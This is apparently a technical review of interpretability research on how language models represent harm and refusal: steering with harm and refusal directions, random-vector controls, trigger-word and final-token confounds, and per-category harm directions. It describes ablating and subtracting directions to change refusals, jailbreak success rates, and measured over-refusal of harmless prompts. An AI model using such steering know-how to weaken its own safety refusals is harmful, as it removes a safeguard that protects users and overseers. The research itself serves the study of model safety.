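The reply-start token may still encode harm information, since the clustering score only shows which difference dominates at a position. Zhao and colleagues mention earlier work that held refusal constant by taking the direction at this token between refused harmful and refused harmless requests. That direction was poor at causing refusals. This fits their view that the token mainly encodes refusal, but it also suggests that whatever still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests there doesn't trigger refusal. They present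 their paper as an existence proof and acknowledge that models may interleave harm and refusal signals in ways they did not examine.

### Extracting the harm direction

The harm direction is the difference between two averages at the request-end token, and the refusal direction is the corresponding difference at the reply-start token:

v(harm) = mean(harmful requests, request-end token) − mean(harmless requests, request-end token)

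v(refusal) = mean(refused requests, reply-start token) − mean(accepted requests, reply-start token)

Zhao and colleagues used nearly the same prompts for both directions, even though the formulas look like different contrasts. The prompts were mostly harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted. Because these prompts don't separate the two directions, the separation comes from the token position. It relies on the clustering result that harm dominates at one position and refusal at the other.

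The two directions had an average cosine of around 0.1 in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues judge this low compared with the refusal direction's average cosines with refused requests (0.57) and accepted requests (−0.14). This comparison is not ideal for two directions measured at different tokens, because a model could store the same information in different coordinates at the two positions, much as it can across layers. The cosine could then be low even if both directions encoded the same information.

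The overlap between a model's harm and refusal directions can vary widely depending on where a researcher measures them. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, extracted both directions from GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At the end of the request, the average harmful and harmless activations were five standard deviations apart along the harm direction, which had a cosine of only 0.16 with a refusal direction from further downstream. When Reblitz-Richardson took both directions at the end of the request, the cosine was 0.977 (after rescaling each coordinate by its spread), because the prompt sets that defined them overlapped. Inside the written reasoning, the refusal direction's cosine with the harm direction was 0.49 on the same scale.

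It is also unclear what cosine to expect by chance. The figure of 0.016 for random directions assumes that activations spread evenly over all 4096 dimensions, and they don't. Reblitz-Richardson estimated the effective number of dimensions with the participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the activations along one of their principal axes. If ten axes had equal variance and the rest had none, the ratio would be 10. At a template token shortly before the reply, it was only about 9 to 15 in four open models. At the last token of the text itself, it was 42 to 97 in the three models with a measurement. In a space as narrow as the one before the reply, unrelated directions often overlap: the 95th percentile of chance cosines was between 0.41 and 0.51 in three of the models. By that standard 0.1 is unremarkable, although the baseline for a pair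 with one direction from each position is probably lower.

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) also found weak alignment in three other models, but they used the difference between successful and failed attacks as a proxy for the refusal direction. In all these comparisons, the two vectors point in different directions. Testing whether they also have different causal effects requires steering.

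### The reply inversion test

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse it, so a refusal alone doesn't show which signal caused it. To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues used their reply inversion test, in which a stronger harm signal should lead to an affirmative reply.

The test presents a prompt as something that a user wants to do, then asks the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" if not. Without steering, the model should answer "No" to "how to kill the lights in my room?", since turning off the lights hurts nobody, and "Certainly" to a request to steal a car.

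If the harm direction encodes how harmful a request is, adding it to the lights prompt should make the request appear dangerous to the model and change the answer to "Certainly". If the refusal direction encodes a tendency to respond negatively, adding it should keep the answer at "No". If it were just another measure of harm, adding it should also produce "Certainly".

The table shows the pattern that Zhao and colleagues report for Qwen2. They plot the results as a "refusal rate", which in this test means how often the model answers "No" to the question, not how often it declines to answer.

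| Request | Answer without steering | Change to the activations | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | add harm direction | shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | add refusal direction | stays at "No" |
| Harmless | No | subtract refusal direction | shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Certainly | subtract harm direction | shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | subtract refusal direction | stays at "Certainly" |

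The third row shows that the refusal direction does influence the reply in this task, so a lack of any effect can't explain why an answer stays the same. Subtracting the direction from a harmless request pushes the answer towards "Certainly", which means that its positive end favours "No", whereas the positive end of the harm direction favours "Certainly".

A simple model shows why the opposite signs matter. Let H be the strength of the harm signal and R the strength of the refusal signal, with positive weights a, b, c and d:

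tendency to refuse an ordinary request = aH + bR

tendency to answer "No" to the harm question = dR − cH

Raising H or R makes the model more likely to refuse an ordinary request. When the model is asked the harm question, raising R still makes the negative reply more likely, but raising H makes it less likely. At least two signals must therefore be involved, because if H and R measured the same signal, raising either one would push the answer the same way within each task. This argument is considerably stronger than the geometric one because it doesn't depend on the cosine between the directions.

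Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with other questions, such as whether the prompt encourages wrongdoing or conflicts with ethical standards, and found similar patterns. Llama 3 also gave consistent results, but with a question about whether complying would be harmful. They changed the wording because models of this size sometimes ignored the question and responded to the original request. The change is reasonable, but it leaves open how often the effect would appear with a question fixed in advance.

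A further check on Qwen2 and Llama 3 ran the steering test separately with harmful-minus-harmless directions from several token positions. The direction from the request-end token changed the most answers about whether a request was harmful. In the clustering result, activations at this position also best matched the request's harmfulness, which links that result to the model's behaviour.

### Where the directions were added

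In the test, Zhao and colleagues added the harm direction only to the tokens before the harm question, but they added the refusal direction to every input token, including the template tokens at the end.

Adding the refusal direction to the request's tokens alone had almost no effect on the model's answers about harm, whether the request was harmful or harmless. If the direction encoded that the request is harmful, adding it there should have changed those answers, as adding the harm direction did.

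Still, the main comparison changes both the direction and its location. The refusal direction is added at the token where the model computes its answer, so it could raise the score of "No" directly. The harm direction can affect the answer only through attention from later tokens. Its effect is therefore less likely to come from simply promoting one word, but some of the contrast between the two directions could come from their placement. Adding the harm direction to every token too would test this. If it still favoured "Certainly", placement could not explain why the two effects have opposite signs.

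### A control with random directions

Steering can also change an answer by disrupting the model. If a model only slightly favors "No", almost any large change to its activations might change its answer to "Certainly", even if the added vector has nothing to do with harm. The standard control is to add random vectors of the same length and count how many answers change.

Reblitz-Richardson applied the test to two newer models. Steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of replies on Qwen2.5 14B and 23% on Llama 3.1 8B, but neither result had a random control. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) then describes a random control on Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 12, with 100 items and 20 random directions. The added vectors were half as long as the activations in one run and equally long in another.

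The harm direction flipped no replies at either length. Adding it consistently made the model more confident that the requests were safe, when it should have done the opposite. The effect was measured with a margin that shows how far the model leans towards one answer, with negative values on the safe side. The average margin was −1.8 before steering and fell to about −3.9 at the shorter length and −4.4 at the longer. Random directions moved the margins towards zero, where a small disturbance can change the answer. At the 95th percentile of the random directions, 61% of replies flipped at the shorter length and 83% at the longer.

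At these strengths, the share of flipped replies therefore measures disruption more than harm. Vectors half as long as the activations are not obviously too long, since the unscaled harm direction was already 44% to 49% as long as the activations in reasoning models that Reblitz-Richardson had tested earlier. Excessive strength alone would also not explain why the harm direction moved every margin towards "safe", when a direction that represents harm should, if anything, have moved them the other way.

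Reblitz-Richardson withdraws the Llama result and bases the causal claim on Qwen2.5 14B. This support is weak because the 33% for Qwen is the same kind of measurement as the 23% that failed the control in Llama. Qwen was not given that control, so nobody knows how many of its replies a random direction of equal length would flip.

It is unclear how far this counts against the original experiments. Zhao and colleagues used Llama 3 and Qwen2, not Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5, and they added the difference in means at its natural length. The refusal direction also gave them a partial control. If any large vector were enough to scramble the answers, subtracting the refusal direction on harmful requests should have changed many answers to "No", and it did not. But one comparison direction is a much weaker control than 20 random ones, and the refusal direction may have differed in length from the harmfulness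 direction.

A vector that disrupts the model by pushing every answer towards indecision can also produce some of the changes that Zhao and colleagues attribute to adding and subtracting harm. It will turn some "No" answers into "Certainly" on harmless requests and some "Certainly" answers into "No" on harmful ones. Researchers can better distinguish the two explanations by testing requests where the model already gives the answer that the harm direction favours. Adding the direction to a harmful request should make "Certainly" more probable, whereas disruption should make it less probable. Researchers can see this difference only if they measure the margin between the two answers rather than just counting flips.

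The steering failure does not affect the clustering result, which involves no steering. It does weaken the inference from "activations at this position vary with harm" to "the model uses this direction when it judges harm". Evidence from Qwen2 and Llama 3 supports that inference, though without a random control. The Llama 3.1 evidence points against it, at least at the layer and strengths tested.

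### Harm or a readiness to say yes

Even a steering effect that survived every control might not show that the direction represents harm. In every version of the question that Zhao and colleagues describe, "Certainly" means the request is harmful and "No" means it is harmless. A direction that made the model more likely to agree with any question would therefore pass the test just as well.

A general inclination to agree is not a very plausible explanation, because adding the harm direction without the question makes models more likely to refuse, whereas an agreeable model should be more willing to help. Although strong in Llama 3, this effect was much weaker in Llama 2 and Qwen2, and the most detailed inversion results come from Qwen2. A more direct check would be to ask whether the request is safe, which would reverse the correct answers. The table compares what three explanations predict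 when a researcher adds the direction.

| Request and question | The direction carries harm | It carries agreement | It only disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: could this cause harm? | moves to "Certainly" | moves to "Certainly" | moves towards indecision |
| Harmful: could this cause harm? | "Certainly" becomes more probable | "Certainly" becomes more probable | moves towards indecision |
| Harmless: is this safe? | moves to "No" | "Certainly" becomes more probable | moves towards indecision |
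| Harmless, with no question added | moves towards refusal | moves towards compliance | no consistent direction |

The direction may affect only how the model answers questions about harm, while the model relies on something else to decide whether to help. There is some evidence against this. Zhao and colleagues extracted the direction from ordinary requests with no harm question attached, so the activations already differed along it before anyone asked for a judgement. But the model may not use that difference until it is asked about harm. To show that it uses the difference without being asked, researchers have to trace the direction's effect on refusal.

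Even with the reversed question, the direction might represent only violent or criminal subject matter. Adding such a direction to the lights prompt could make the model take "kill" literally. The model would then answer that the request could cause harm, deny that it is safe, and perhaps refuse it. These results would match those expected from a harm direction in every row of the table.

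## Harmful meaning or alarming words

Harmful requests tend to contain words such as "steal" or "bomb", so a supposed harm direction might respond only to alarming vocabulary. Researchers test this with harmless requests that contain alarming words and harmful requests that don't, or by adding alarming words to otherwise unchanged requests. Their results suggest that refusal depends mainly on what the user asks for, and that alarming words matter most when the model might either refuse or comply. The evidence about the harm direction itself is weaker, because in one large set of small models the direction mostly reflected the token at the end of the request.

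### Separating harm from vocabulary

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, sorted prompts from public collections into four groups of 120, by whether the request was harmful and whether it used trigger words. Kwon preregistered the test, fixing the list of trigger words and the labels before looking at any outcome. The test used Qwen2.5 1.5B. A probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca prompts gave each request a harm score between 0 and 1, from the model's activation at the last token of the prompt.

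| Request | Source | Refusal rate | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without trigger words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, but sounds harmful | XSTest | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, without trigger words | Alpaca | 8% | 0.035 |

The model refused all the harmful requests that lacked trigger words, so alarming words are not necessary for this model to refuse. They can apparently cause a refusal, though, since it also refused more than half of the harmless requests that merely sounded harmful.

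The harm scores in the third row average 0.225, so at most 45% of those requests can have scored 0.5 or higher. Yet the model refused 59% of them, so it must have over-refused at least some requests that the probe scored as harmless. The probe's score therefore doesn't simply reflect whether the model refuses.

Kwon summarised the refusal rates with a logistic regression:

log-odds of refusal = constant + 5.12 × harm + 2.20 × trigger words

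If both variables take the values 0 and 1, trigger words multiply the odds of refusal by e^2.20, or about 9. That would raise a request's chance of refusal from 50% to 90%, but from 99% to only 99.9%. The effect is therefore much easier to see in requests the model refuses about half the time than in those it would almost always refuse anyway.

The weight for harm is harder to interpret. The model refused every harmful request in both cells, so a larger weight on harm always fits the data better, and an unrestricted fit would push the weight towards infinity. The value of 5.12 must therefore depend on how the fitting procedure limits large weights. Harm clearly has the larger effect, but the ratio of 5.12 to 2.20 doesn't measure how much larger it is.

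Kwon reran the test on SmolLM2 1.7B, a Hugging Face model, chosen because it refuses only 63% of plain harmful requests, which leaves room for wording to change the rate. The model refused 66% of harmful requests with trigger words, 59% of harmful requests without them, and 12% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The weights were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for words. Kwon interprets the 7-point difference between the two harmful groups as a small effect of vocabulary. If this run also had 120 prompts per cell, the difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

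The cleanest comparison is between the two harmful cells, since both come from AdvBench. The two harmless cells come from different collections, so Kwon treats the gap between 59% and 8% as an upper bound on the effect of words. The comparison of harmful with harmless requests has the same weakness. AdvBench requests share a style, typically a blunt instruction to write or explain something, and a model that reacted to this style would also refuse the requests in both harmful cells. The probe was also trained on AdvBench, so its high score for requests without trigger words might partly reflect style. No list of trigger words is complete, so a request in the second row may still describe a crime in words the list omits.

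Kwon also withdrew an earlier conclusion because of how the XSTest prompts are worded. On XSTest, a harm direction and a refusal direction had a cosine of about 0.1 in deep layers, which Kwon first took to mean that refusal relies on a feature separate from harm. But the mismatches between harm and refusal in XSTest are mostly cases where a model refuses a harmless request that sounds harmful. A refusal direction computed from those prompts therefore partly encodes alarming words, which lowers its cosine with the harm direction. Zhao and colleagues reported a similar cosine for Llama 2, but they mainly used prompts on which harm and refusal coincide, so this explanation doesn't apply to their result.

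Other studies find that probes rely more heavily on vocabulary. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and the paper concludes that they mostly learn trigger words and instruction patterns. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes clearly outperformed a words-only baseline on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but on an independent set they lost much of that advantage and flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) ranked the words that most strongly activated probes for particular kinds of harm. Many were relevant, but the lists also included "say", "top" and "stopped".

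These results are stronger evidence about probes than about models, since a probe's output can depend on vocabulary even if the model's refusals do not.

### Inserting a harm word

Inserting a word into a prompt changes less than switching from one collection of prompts to another. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) did this in *Which Words a Model Fears* with eight chat models of up to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. Their first experiment used 321 harmful prompts that Qwen3.5 4B refused at most 80% of the time. They inserted one word from a list of 99 harm words into each prompt and changed nothing else. Refusal rose by 32 percentage points when the word came at the start, 18 in the middle and 30 at the end. On 130 of these prompts that all eight models had at least sometimes answered, a word at the end raised refusal by 10 to 49 points, depending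 on the model.

This fits with Kwon's finding that trigger words made no difference to harmful requests in Qwen2.5 1.5B. That model already refused all of them, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose prompts on which refusal could still increase. Because of that choice, their figures probably overstate the effect on a typical harmful request. Some of the increase may also come from adding a stray word, whatever its meaning, since they compared the results with those for the unmodified prompt.

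Their second experiment deals with the stray word. They crossed 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, each consisting of a harm word and a neutral word of matched length, such as "illegal" and "compass". For each of the 2,304 combinations, they appended first one word and then the other, and recorded the activations at the last two tokens before the reply:

D = activation with the harm word − activation with the neutral word

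The subtraction cancels what the two versions have in common, including the effect of appending any word at all. They then split D into four parts:

D = shared part + prompt effect + word effect + remainder

The shared part, which serves as the direction, is the average of D over all combinations. At the first of the two tokens, it accounted for 30% of D's squared length, twice as much as the differences between words (15%). The prompt effect accounted for 32% and the remainder for 23%. Most harm words therefore pushed the activations in a similar direction. The least typical words, "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", also had the weakest effects on refusal.

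To check whether the push predicts refusal, Zhang and colleagues computed the direction from three quarters of the prompts and words and tested it on combinations of the remaining prompts and words. The harm word pushed the activation the expected way in 95% of these combinations. The size of the push had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the rise in refusal, even after they removed the average effect of each prompt and each word. The direction therefore helps to predict which prompts a given word will affect most, not only which words are strong overall.

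All eight models showed the link on other prompts and words, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.77. In each model, the direction predicted refusal better than at least 997 of 1,000 random directions. In steering tests, adding 1.5 times the average push to the original prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 points, and subtracting the same amount from prompts with an inserted word undid 41% to 92% of the rise. Random directions of equal length moved refusal by at most 2 points. Zhang and colleagues also strengthened random directions until they disturbed the model's predictions on harmless prompts as much as the real one did, but they still affected refusal less in every model, so disruption is unlikely to explain the steering results.

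### Whether the word changes the request

When an inserted word makes a model refuse more often, the model may be reacting to the word whatever it means, or the word may have changed what the request appears to be. In a separate chat, Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 4B to name the word that someone had inserted by accident. On some prompts it named the word with a probability above 90%, so it could recognise that the word didn't belong, at least when asked. Refusal had still risen by 19 to 33 points on those prompts.

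Zhang and colleagues appended ten words, mostly sexual terms, to 20 harmless prompts. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words, and 98.6% of the refusals addressed the appended word as part of the request. A harmless request that ends in a sexual term is at least ambiguous, and a model that tries to make sense of the whole text might interpret it as a request for something harmful. The experiment therefore shows that one word can tip the decision, but not that the model ignores meaning.

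A word's effect also depends on its context. Zhang and colleagues measured the push of 71,583 words on two sets of harmless prompts. One set contained only prompts that the model tended to refuse, taken from OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that look unsafe but are not. The other contained ordinary requests. "Bomb" ranked at the 97th percentile on the first set and the 70th on the second, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32. If the model only checked for words on a fixed list, the two rankings would be much the same.

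XSTest allows a more direct comparison because its safe prompts and their harmful counterparts had the same top word, "kill". A randomly chosen harmful prompt still scored higher on the direction than a randomly chosen safe one in 94–99.8% of cases. A direction built entirely from differences between single words could therefore distinguish killing a process from killing a person.

The timing inside the network is also evidence against a simple keyword trigger. At the position of the inserted word, 70–88% of the difference was specific to that word, and it hardly predicted refusal (correlation of about 0.2). The shared push dominated only at the tokens before the reply, from the middle layers onward. Qwen3.5 4B attended no more to a harm word than to its neutral partner, and the MLPs, mostly in later layers, contributed 73% of the push. This differs from earlier work, which traced over-refusal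 to excessive attention to harmful words.

This direction may not be a harm direction. Zhang and colleagues measured it just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal dominates, so the separation of the XSTest prompts could partly reflect the coming refusal. The effect of an inserted word is also ambiguous. The word might make the model perceive more harm, or it might make refusal more likely without increasing perceived harm. Kwon's model refused some requests that had low harm scores, which suggests that the second is possible. A researcher could test this by inserting a word early in a prompt and checking whether the harm signal at the request-end token rises.

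### The last-token confound

The identity of the request-end token can confound measurements taken there, because the activation at any position reflects the token at that position. If the harmful requests in a study tend to end in different tokens from the harmless ones, the difference between their mean activations will include the difference between those tokens.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* with 75 models of 1 billion parameters. The models were pretrained separately, three on each of 25 data mixtures, and then received the same safety training. The team computed a harm direction for each model from 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, at the last token of the instruction, as Zhao and colleagues had done. The harmful instructions came from AdvBench and two similar collections, and the harmless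 ones came from Alpaca. Of the harmful instructions, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

They then projected other prompts onto the direction and measured how much the final token explained:

share explained = variance between the averages for each final token / total variance

The share was 97–99% in 71 of the 75 models and 3–5% in the other four. Chang and colleagues don't know what the direction represents in those four.

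A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activation at the request-end token has two coordinates. The first is 10 if the request ends in a word and 0 if it ends in a full stop. The second is 2 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is not. With the proportions above, the difference in means is

(10 × (0.84 − 0.19), 2) = (6.5, 2)

Scaled to length 1, this is about (0.96, 0.29), which gives these projections:

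| Request | Activation | Projection | After centring within final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, ends in a word | (10, 2) | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| Harmless, ends in a word | (10, 0) | 9.6 | −0.3 |
| Harmful, ends in a full stop | (0, 2) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Harmless, ends in a full stop | (0, 0) | 0 | −0.3 |

A harmless request without a full stop scores far higher on this direction than a harmful one with a full stop. If the four combinations of harmfulness and punctuation are equally common, the final token explains 99.6% of the variance in scores. On the original, unmatched prompts, the direction would still seem to separate harmful from harmless requests fairly well.

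Agreement between models doesn't help to detect the confound. Within 21 of the 25 data mixtures, the projections of separately trained models had an average correlation of about 0.99 because all the models were given the same final tokens. This correlation could easily be mistaken for evidence of a very robust harm representation.

The figure of 97–99% may still exaggerate the problem. The study's main prompt set consists of 3,212 harmful requests inside jailbreak attempts, prompts designed to get past a model's refusal. If the figure refers to these prompts, harm could not have explained much of the variance in any model, because it varied little among them.

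### Controls for wording and final tokens

The most direct remedy is to build the direction from matched pairs of requests that differ in harm but share their topic, phrasing and final token. If equal shares of the harmful and harmless requests in the example ended in a word, the first coordinate would cancel and the difference would be (0, 2). But good pairs are hard to write, because changing whether a request is harmful usually requires changing at least one word.

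Researchers can centre within the final token using prompts they already have. They take each prompt's projection and subtract the average projection of all prompts with the same final token, as in the last column of the table. When Chang and colleagues did this, the average correlation between separately trained models in those 21 mixtures fell to 0.74. The models therefore share something along this direction beyond the final token, but it need not be harm. Centring also requires both harmful and harmless prompts for each final token. If every harmful request ended in a word and every harmless one in a full stop, centring would remove the harm signal along with the confound.

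Comparing a steering direction with random directions helps researchers avoid mistaking disruption for a steering effect, but it can't show whether the direction encodes punctuation, because a punctuation direction may well have a larger effect than a random one. Projecting prompts onto random directions would at least show whether the final token dominates the activations at that position in general or only along the harm direction.

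The refusal direction is less vulnerable to this confound, since the token just before the reply is the same for every prompt. In the models Chang and colleagues examined, the request's final token still explained 19–57% of the variance in projections onto this direction, because later positions carry information forward from earlier ones. When they compared pairs of separately trained models, the model with the higher refusal projection on a prompt also tended to refuse it more often, with a correlation of 0.575. The correlation was 0.580 after they centred both the projections and the refusal rates among prompts with the same final token. The link between this direction and refusal therefore doesn't depend on how requests end.

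### How far the confound reaches

The clustering result of Zhao and colleagues is the most open to an explanation based on surface features of the prompts. XSTest's prompts are questions that end in question marks, whereas AdvBench's instructions often have no final punctuation. At the request-end token, this difference could make refused harmless requests from XSTest resemble accepted harmless ones, and accepted harmful requests from AdvBench resemble refused harmful ones. Much of this resemblance would disappear at the reply-start token, which is the same for every prompt. The reversal between the two positions is evidence against a general effect of style, but an effect of the final token could produce part of the same pattern. This explanation would be weaker for the accepted harmful requests from SORRY-Bench if they end in punctuation.

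This problem affects the steering results less. In the example, adding the unscaled difference (6.5, 2) to a harmless request adds the full 2 units of harm, however large the other coordinate is. A direction can therefore be almost useless for measuring harm but still contain enough of it to steer the model. Punctuation alone also doesn't obviously explain why adding the direction moves answers about harm towards "Certainly" and subtracting it moves them towards "No". The lack of a random control is the more serious weakness of the steering experiments.

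Kwon measured refusal rates without using a direction, so the confound can't affect that measurement, but the harm scores may partly reflect AdvBench's style. The inserted-word experiment is the most reliable because each harm word was paired with a neutral word in the same place, and the direction predicted refusal for prompts and words that weren't used to compute it. The experiment shows that wording influences refusal, and the XSTest comparison suggests that this influence depends on context.

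The claim that the request-end token represents harm still needs a test on safe and harmful prompts that end the same way. XSTest would suit this well, since its prompts of both kinds share much of their vocabulary and end in question marks. If a harm direction computed from half of the pairs separated safe from harmful prompts in the other half at that token, neither punctuation nor the shared words could explain the separation.

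## One harm signal or many

Researchers usually compute a harm direction from a mixed collection of requests about fraud, weapons, hate speech and other harms. This method would produce a single vector even if the model represented each kind of harm separately, so the vector doesn't show that the model tracks harm as a single quantity. Directions computed for separate kinds of harm overlap, but the parts that don't overlap can also change a model's judgement of a request. The measured overlap depends heavily on which harmless requests the researchers use for comparison.

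### How separate features share a component

Features for "illegal", "violence" and "fraud" can be distinct without being unrelated, because their directions need not be at right angles. Suppose activations have two coordinates. Violent requests differ from harmless ones by (4, 2) on average, and fraudulent requests by (4, −2). These two directions have a cosine of 0.6, and their average, (4, 0), is the general harm direction. If g is this average scaled to length 1, the category part of a direction v is what remains after ablating g:

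category part = v − (v·g)g

| Kind of harm | Direction | General part | Category part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | (4, 2) | (4, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Fraud | (4, −2) | (4, 0) | (0, −2) |

Features for "violence" and "fraud" could point along (4, 2) and (4, −2), while a feature for "illegal" points along (1, 0) and is active on both kinds of request. The model could then use the first coordinate to detect harm and the second to distinguish violence from fraud. But the second coordinate might also contribute to detecting harm, and the geometry alone can't show whether it does.

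### Probes for 55 kinds of harm

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each kind of harm in CatQA, a collection of harmful questions with 11 categories of five subcategories each. (This is the study whose probes responded to words such as "say" and "stopped".) Each probe learned to distinguish ten questions in its subcategory from ten Alpaca prompts, using the outputs of the attention steps at all tokens. The probes were about 90% accurate on held-out data.

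Shah and colleagues measured how many dimensions the 55 weight vectors span by putting them side by side in a matrix and computing its singular value decomposition. This finds the direction that accounts for the most of the vectors' total squared length, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. Each direction has a singular value σ, and its share of the total is σ² divided by the sum of all the σ². The effective rank is the smallest number of directions whose shares add up to at least a chosen threshold. In the example above, the squared singular values are 32 and 8, so the first direction accounts for 80% of the total. The effective rank is therefore 1 at a threshold of 80% and 2 at 95%.

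For the 55 probes, the effective rank at 95% was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. If the probes' weight vectors were equally long and equally similar to one another, a rank of 1 would require a cosine of about 0.95 between any two. The probes for racial hate and tax planning, both on CatQA's list, would then point in almost the same direction.

That is suspiciously high, and the harmless prompts may explain it. Each probe contrasts a different set of questions with the same ten Alpaca prompts, so all 55 can rely on whatever is unusual about those ten. An example using differences in means shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two kinds of harm have the averages (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have a cosine of 0, and the harmless average is (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the harmless average gives the harm directions (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.5. If the harmless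 average is (0, 0, 3), perhaps because Alpaca's instructions differ in style from CatQA's questions, the cosine rises to 0.9.

Two further results suggest that the low rank is a property of the probes more than of the model. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were still about 87% accurate, so much usable information lay outside the original directions. They also grouped the original weight vectors by similarity and compared the groups with CatQA's categories. The average adjusted Rand index was 0.0003, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The small differences between the probes therefore don't reflect the kinds of harm in any obvious way, though with ten questions per probe they may be mostly noise.

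### Steering and removing the dominant direction

Shah and colleagues then ablated the dominant direction, the one with the largest singular value, from the attention outputs of five layers. They used a separate safety classifier to score the model's replies to 100 JailbreakBench requests. Without ablation, 89% of replies were safe. Ablating the dominant direction raised this to 91%, as did ablating all 55 directions, but a difference of two replies in 100 could easily be chance. If the model needed the dominant direction to recognise harm, ablating it should have made the model answer more harmful requests, and it did not. However, the information could have reached the reply through parts of the model that were not ablated.

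Steering had a much larger effect. Subtracting the dominant direction, while keeping the activation's length constant, raised the share of safe replies to as much as 100% and slightly lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test. It also reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2 7B, AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without steering. When the team repeated the Llama experiment with directions from the residual stream, steering gave no consistent improvement.

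These results are hard to interpret as evidence about harm perception. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so subtracting it might have weakened the model's harm signal or strengthened it. If it weakened the signal, the safer replies would suggest that the direction concerns producing harmful text, but if it strengthened the signal, they would fit a model that refuses because it perceives more harm. Shah and colleagues also don't report a comparison with random directions.

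Different kinds of harmful output do seem to depend on some of the same weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing weights involved in one kind of harmful reply substantially reduced other kinds too. But a model could use shared weights to produce harmful text and still recognise harmful requests in several separate ways.

### Harm directions differ more than refusal directions

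Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction and a refusal direction for each CatQA category. In Qwen2 7B, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the other categories' harm directions, while the refusal direction for the same category averaged 0.89 with the other refusal directions. Harm directions also varied by category in Llama 2 and Llama 3, though less so in Llama 2. They interpret these results to mean that the request-end token carries a detailed representation of the risk, while the reply-start token carries a more uniform signal to refuse.

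The gap between 0.6 and 0.89 probably overstates the difference between harm and refusal. Requests in different categories differ in topic and final word, which pushes their directions apart at the request-end token. Near the reply-start token, even unrelated directions tend to overlap. The 0.6 may also be too high as a measure of shared harm if Zhao and colleagues compared every category with the same harmless requests, as their usual procedure suggests they did.

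Refusal directions are similar only when the reasons for refusing are similar. Joad and colleagues found that directions for safety refusals grouped together, apart from those for refusing requests that a model can't fulfil or that lack necessary detail. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) measured an angle of 75 degrees in Gemma 2 9B between the directions for refusing harmful requests and for refusing requests about the model itself. A classifier trained directly on these two groups could also separate them, so the difference doesn't depend on a shared set of ordinary prompts.

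Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the differences between harm directions affect the model's judgement. They took harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence, asked Qwen2 whether each could cause harm, and subtracted the harm direction of one category at a time. The table gives the share of "No" answers at the best layer for each direction.

| Direction subtracted | Answers "No" |
|---|---|
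| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

Subtracting the average worked only about half the time. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting the general direction (4, 0) from a violent request leaves the category part (0, 2), which the model may still treat as harmful. The average's length could also explain some of the gap, because averaging 11 equally long vectors whose pairwise cosines are all 0.6 gives a vector 20% shorter than each of them. Subtracting it without rescaling is therefore a weaker intervention. Zhao and colleagues report this test for only one category of request, so neither explanation shows that hate and adult content are interchangeable in general.

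### Isolating the category part

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) study the category part itself in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and built 100 pairs of requests for each of the 11 CatQA categories, matching each harmful request with a harmless one of similar topic and form. For example, one request asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and its partner asks the same about heirloom tomatoes. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one.

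Each category has its own harmless requests, so the overlap between categories can't come from a shared comparison set. The sample pairs also end in the same punctuation mark, which should remove most of the final-token confound.

Park and colleagues computed a direction for each category at the request-end token, and a general direction from another 100 pairs spread roughly evenly across the categories. They then subtracted from each category direction its projection onto the general direction, as in the table for violence and fraud. The remainder, which they call the category residual, has a cosine of zero with the general direction at the same layer.

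They next added these category parts to 100 harmless Alpaca requests and asked the model whether each request could cause harm. If a category part represented only a topic, the answer should have stayed "No". For some categories it did not:

- The parts for hate, harassment and violence and for adult content produced the most "Certainly" answers in all three models.
- Child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects.
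- Fraud, economic harm, malware, political campaigning and financial advice had little or none.

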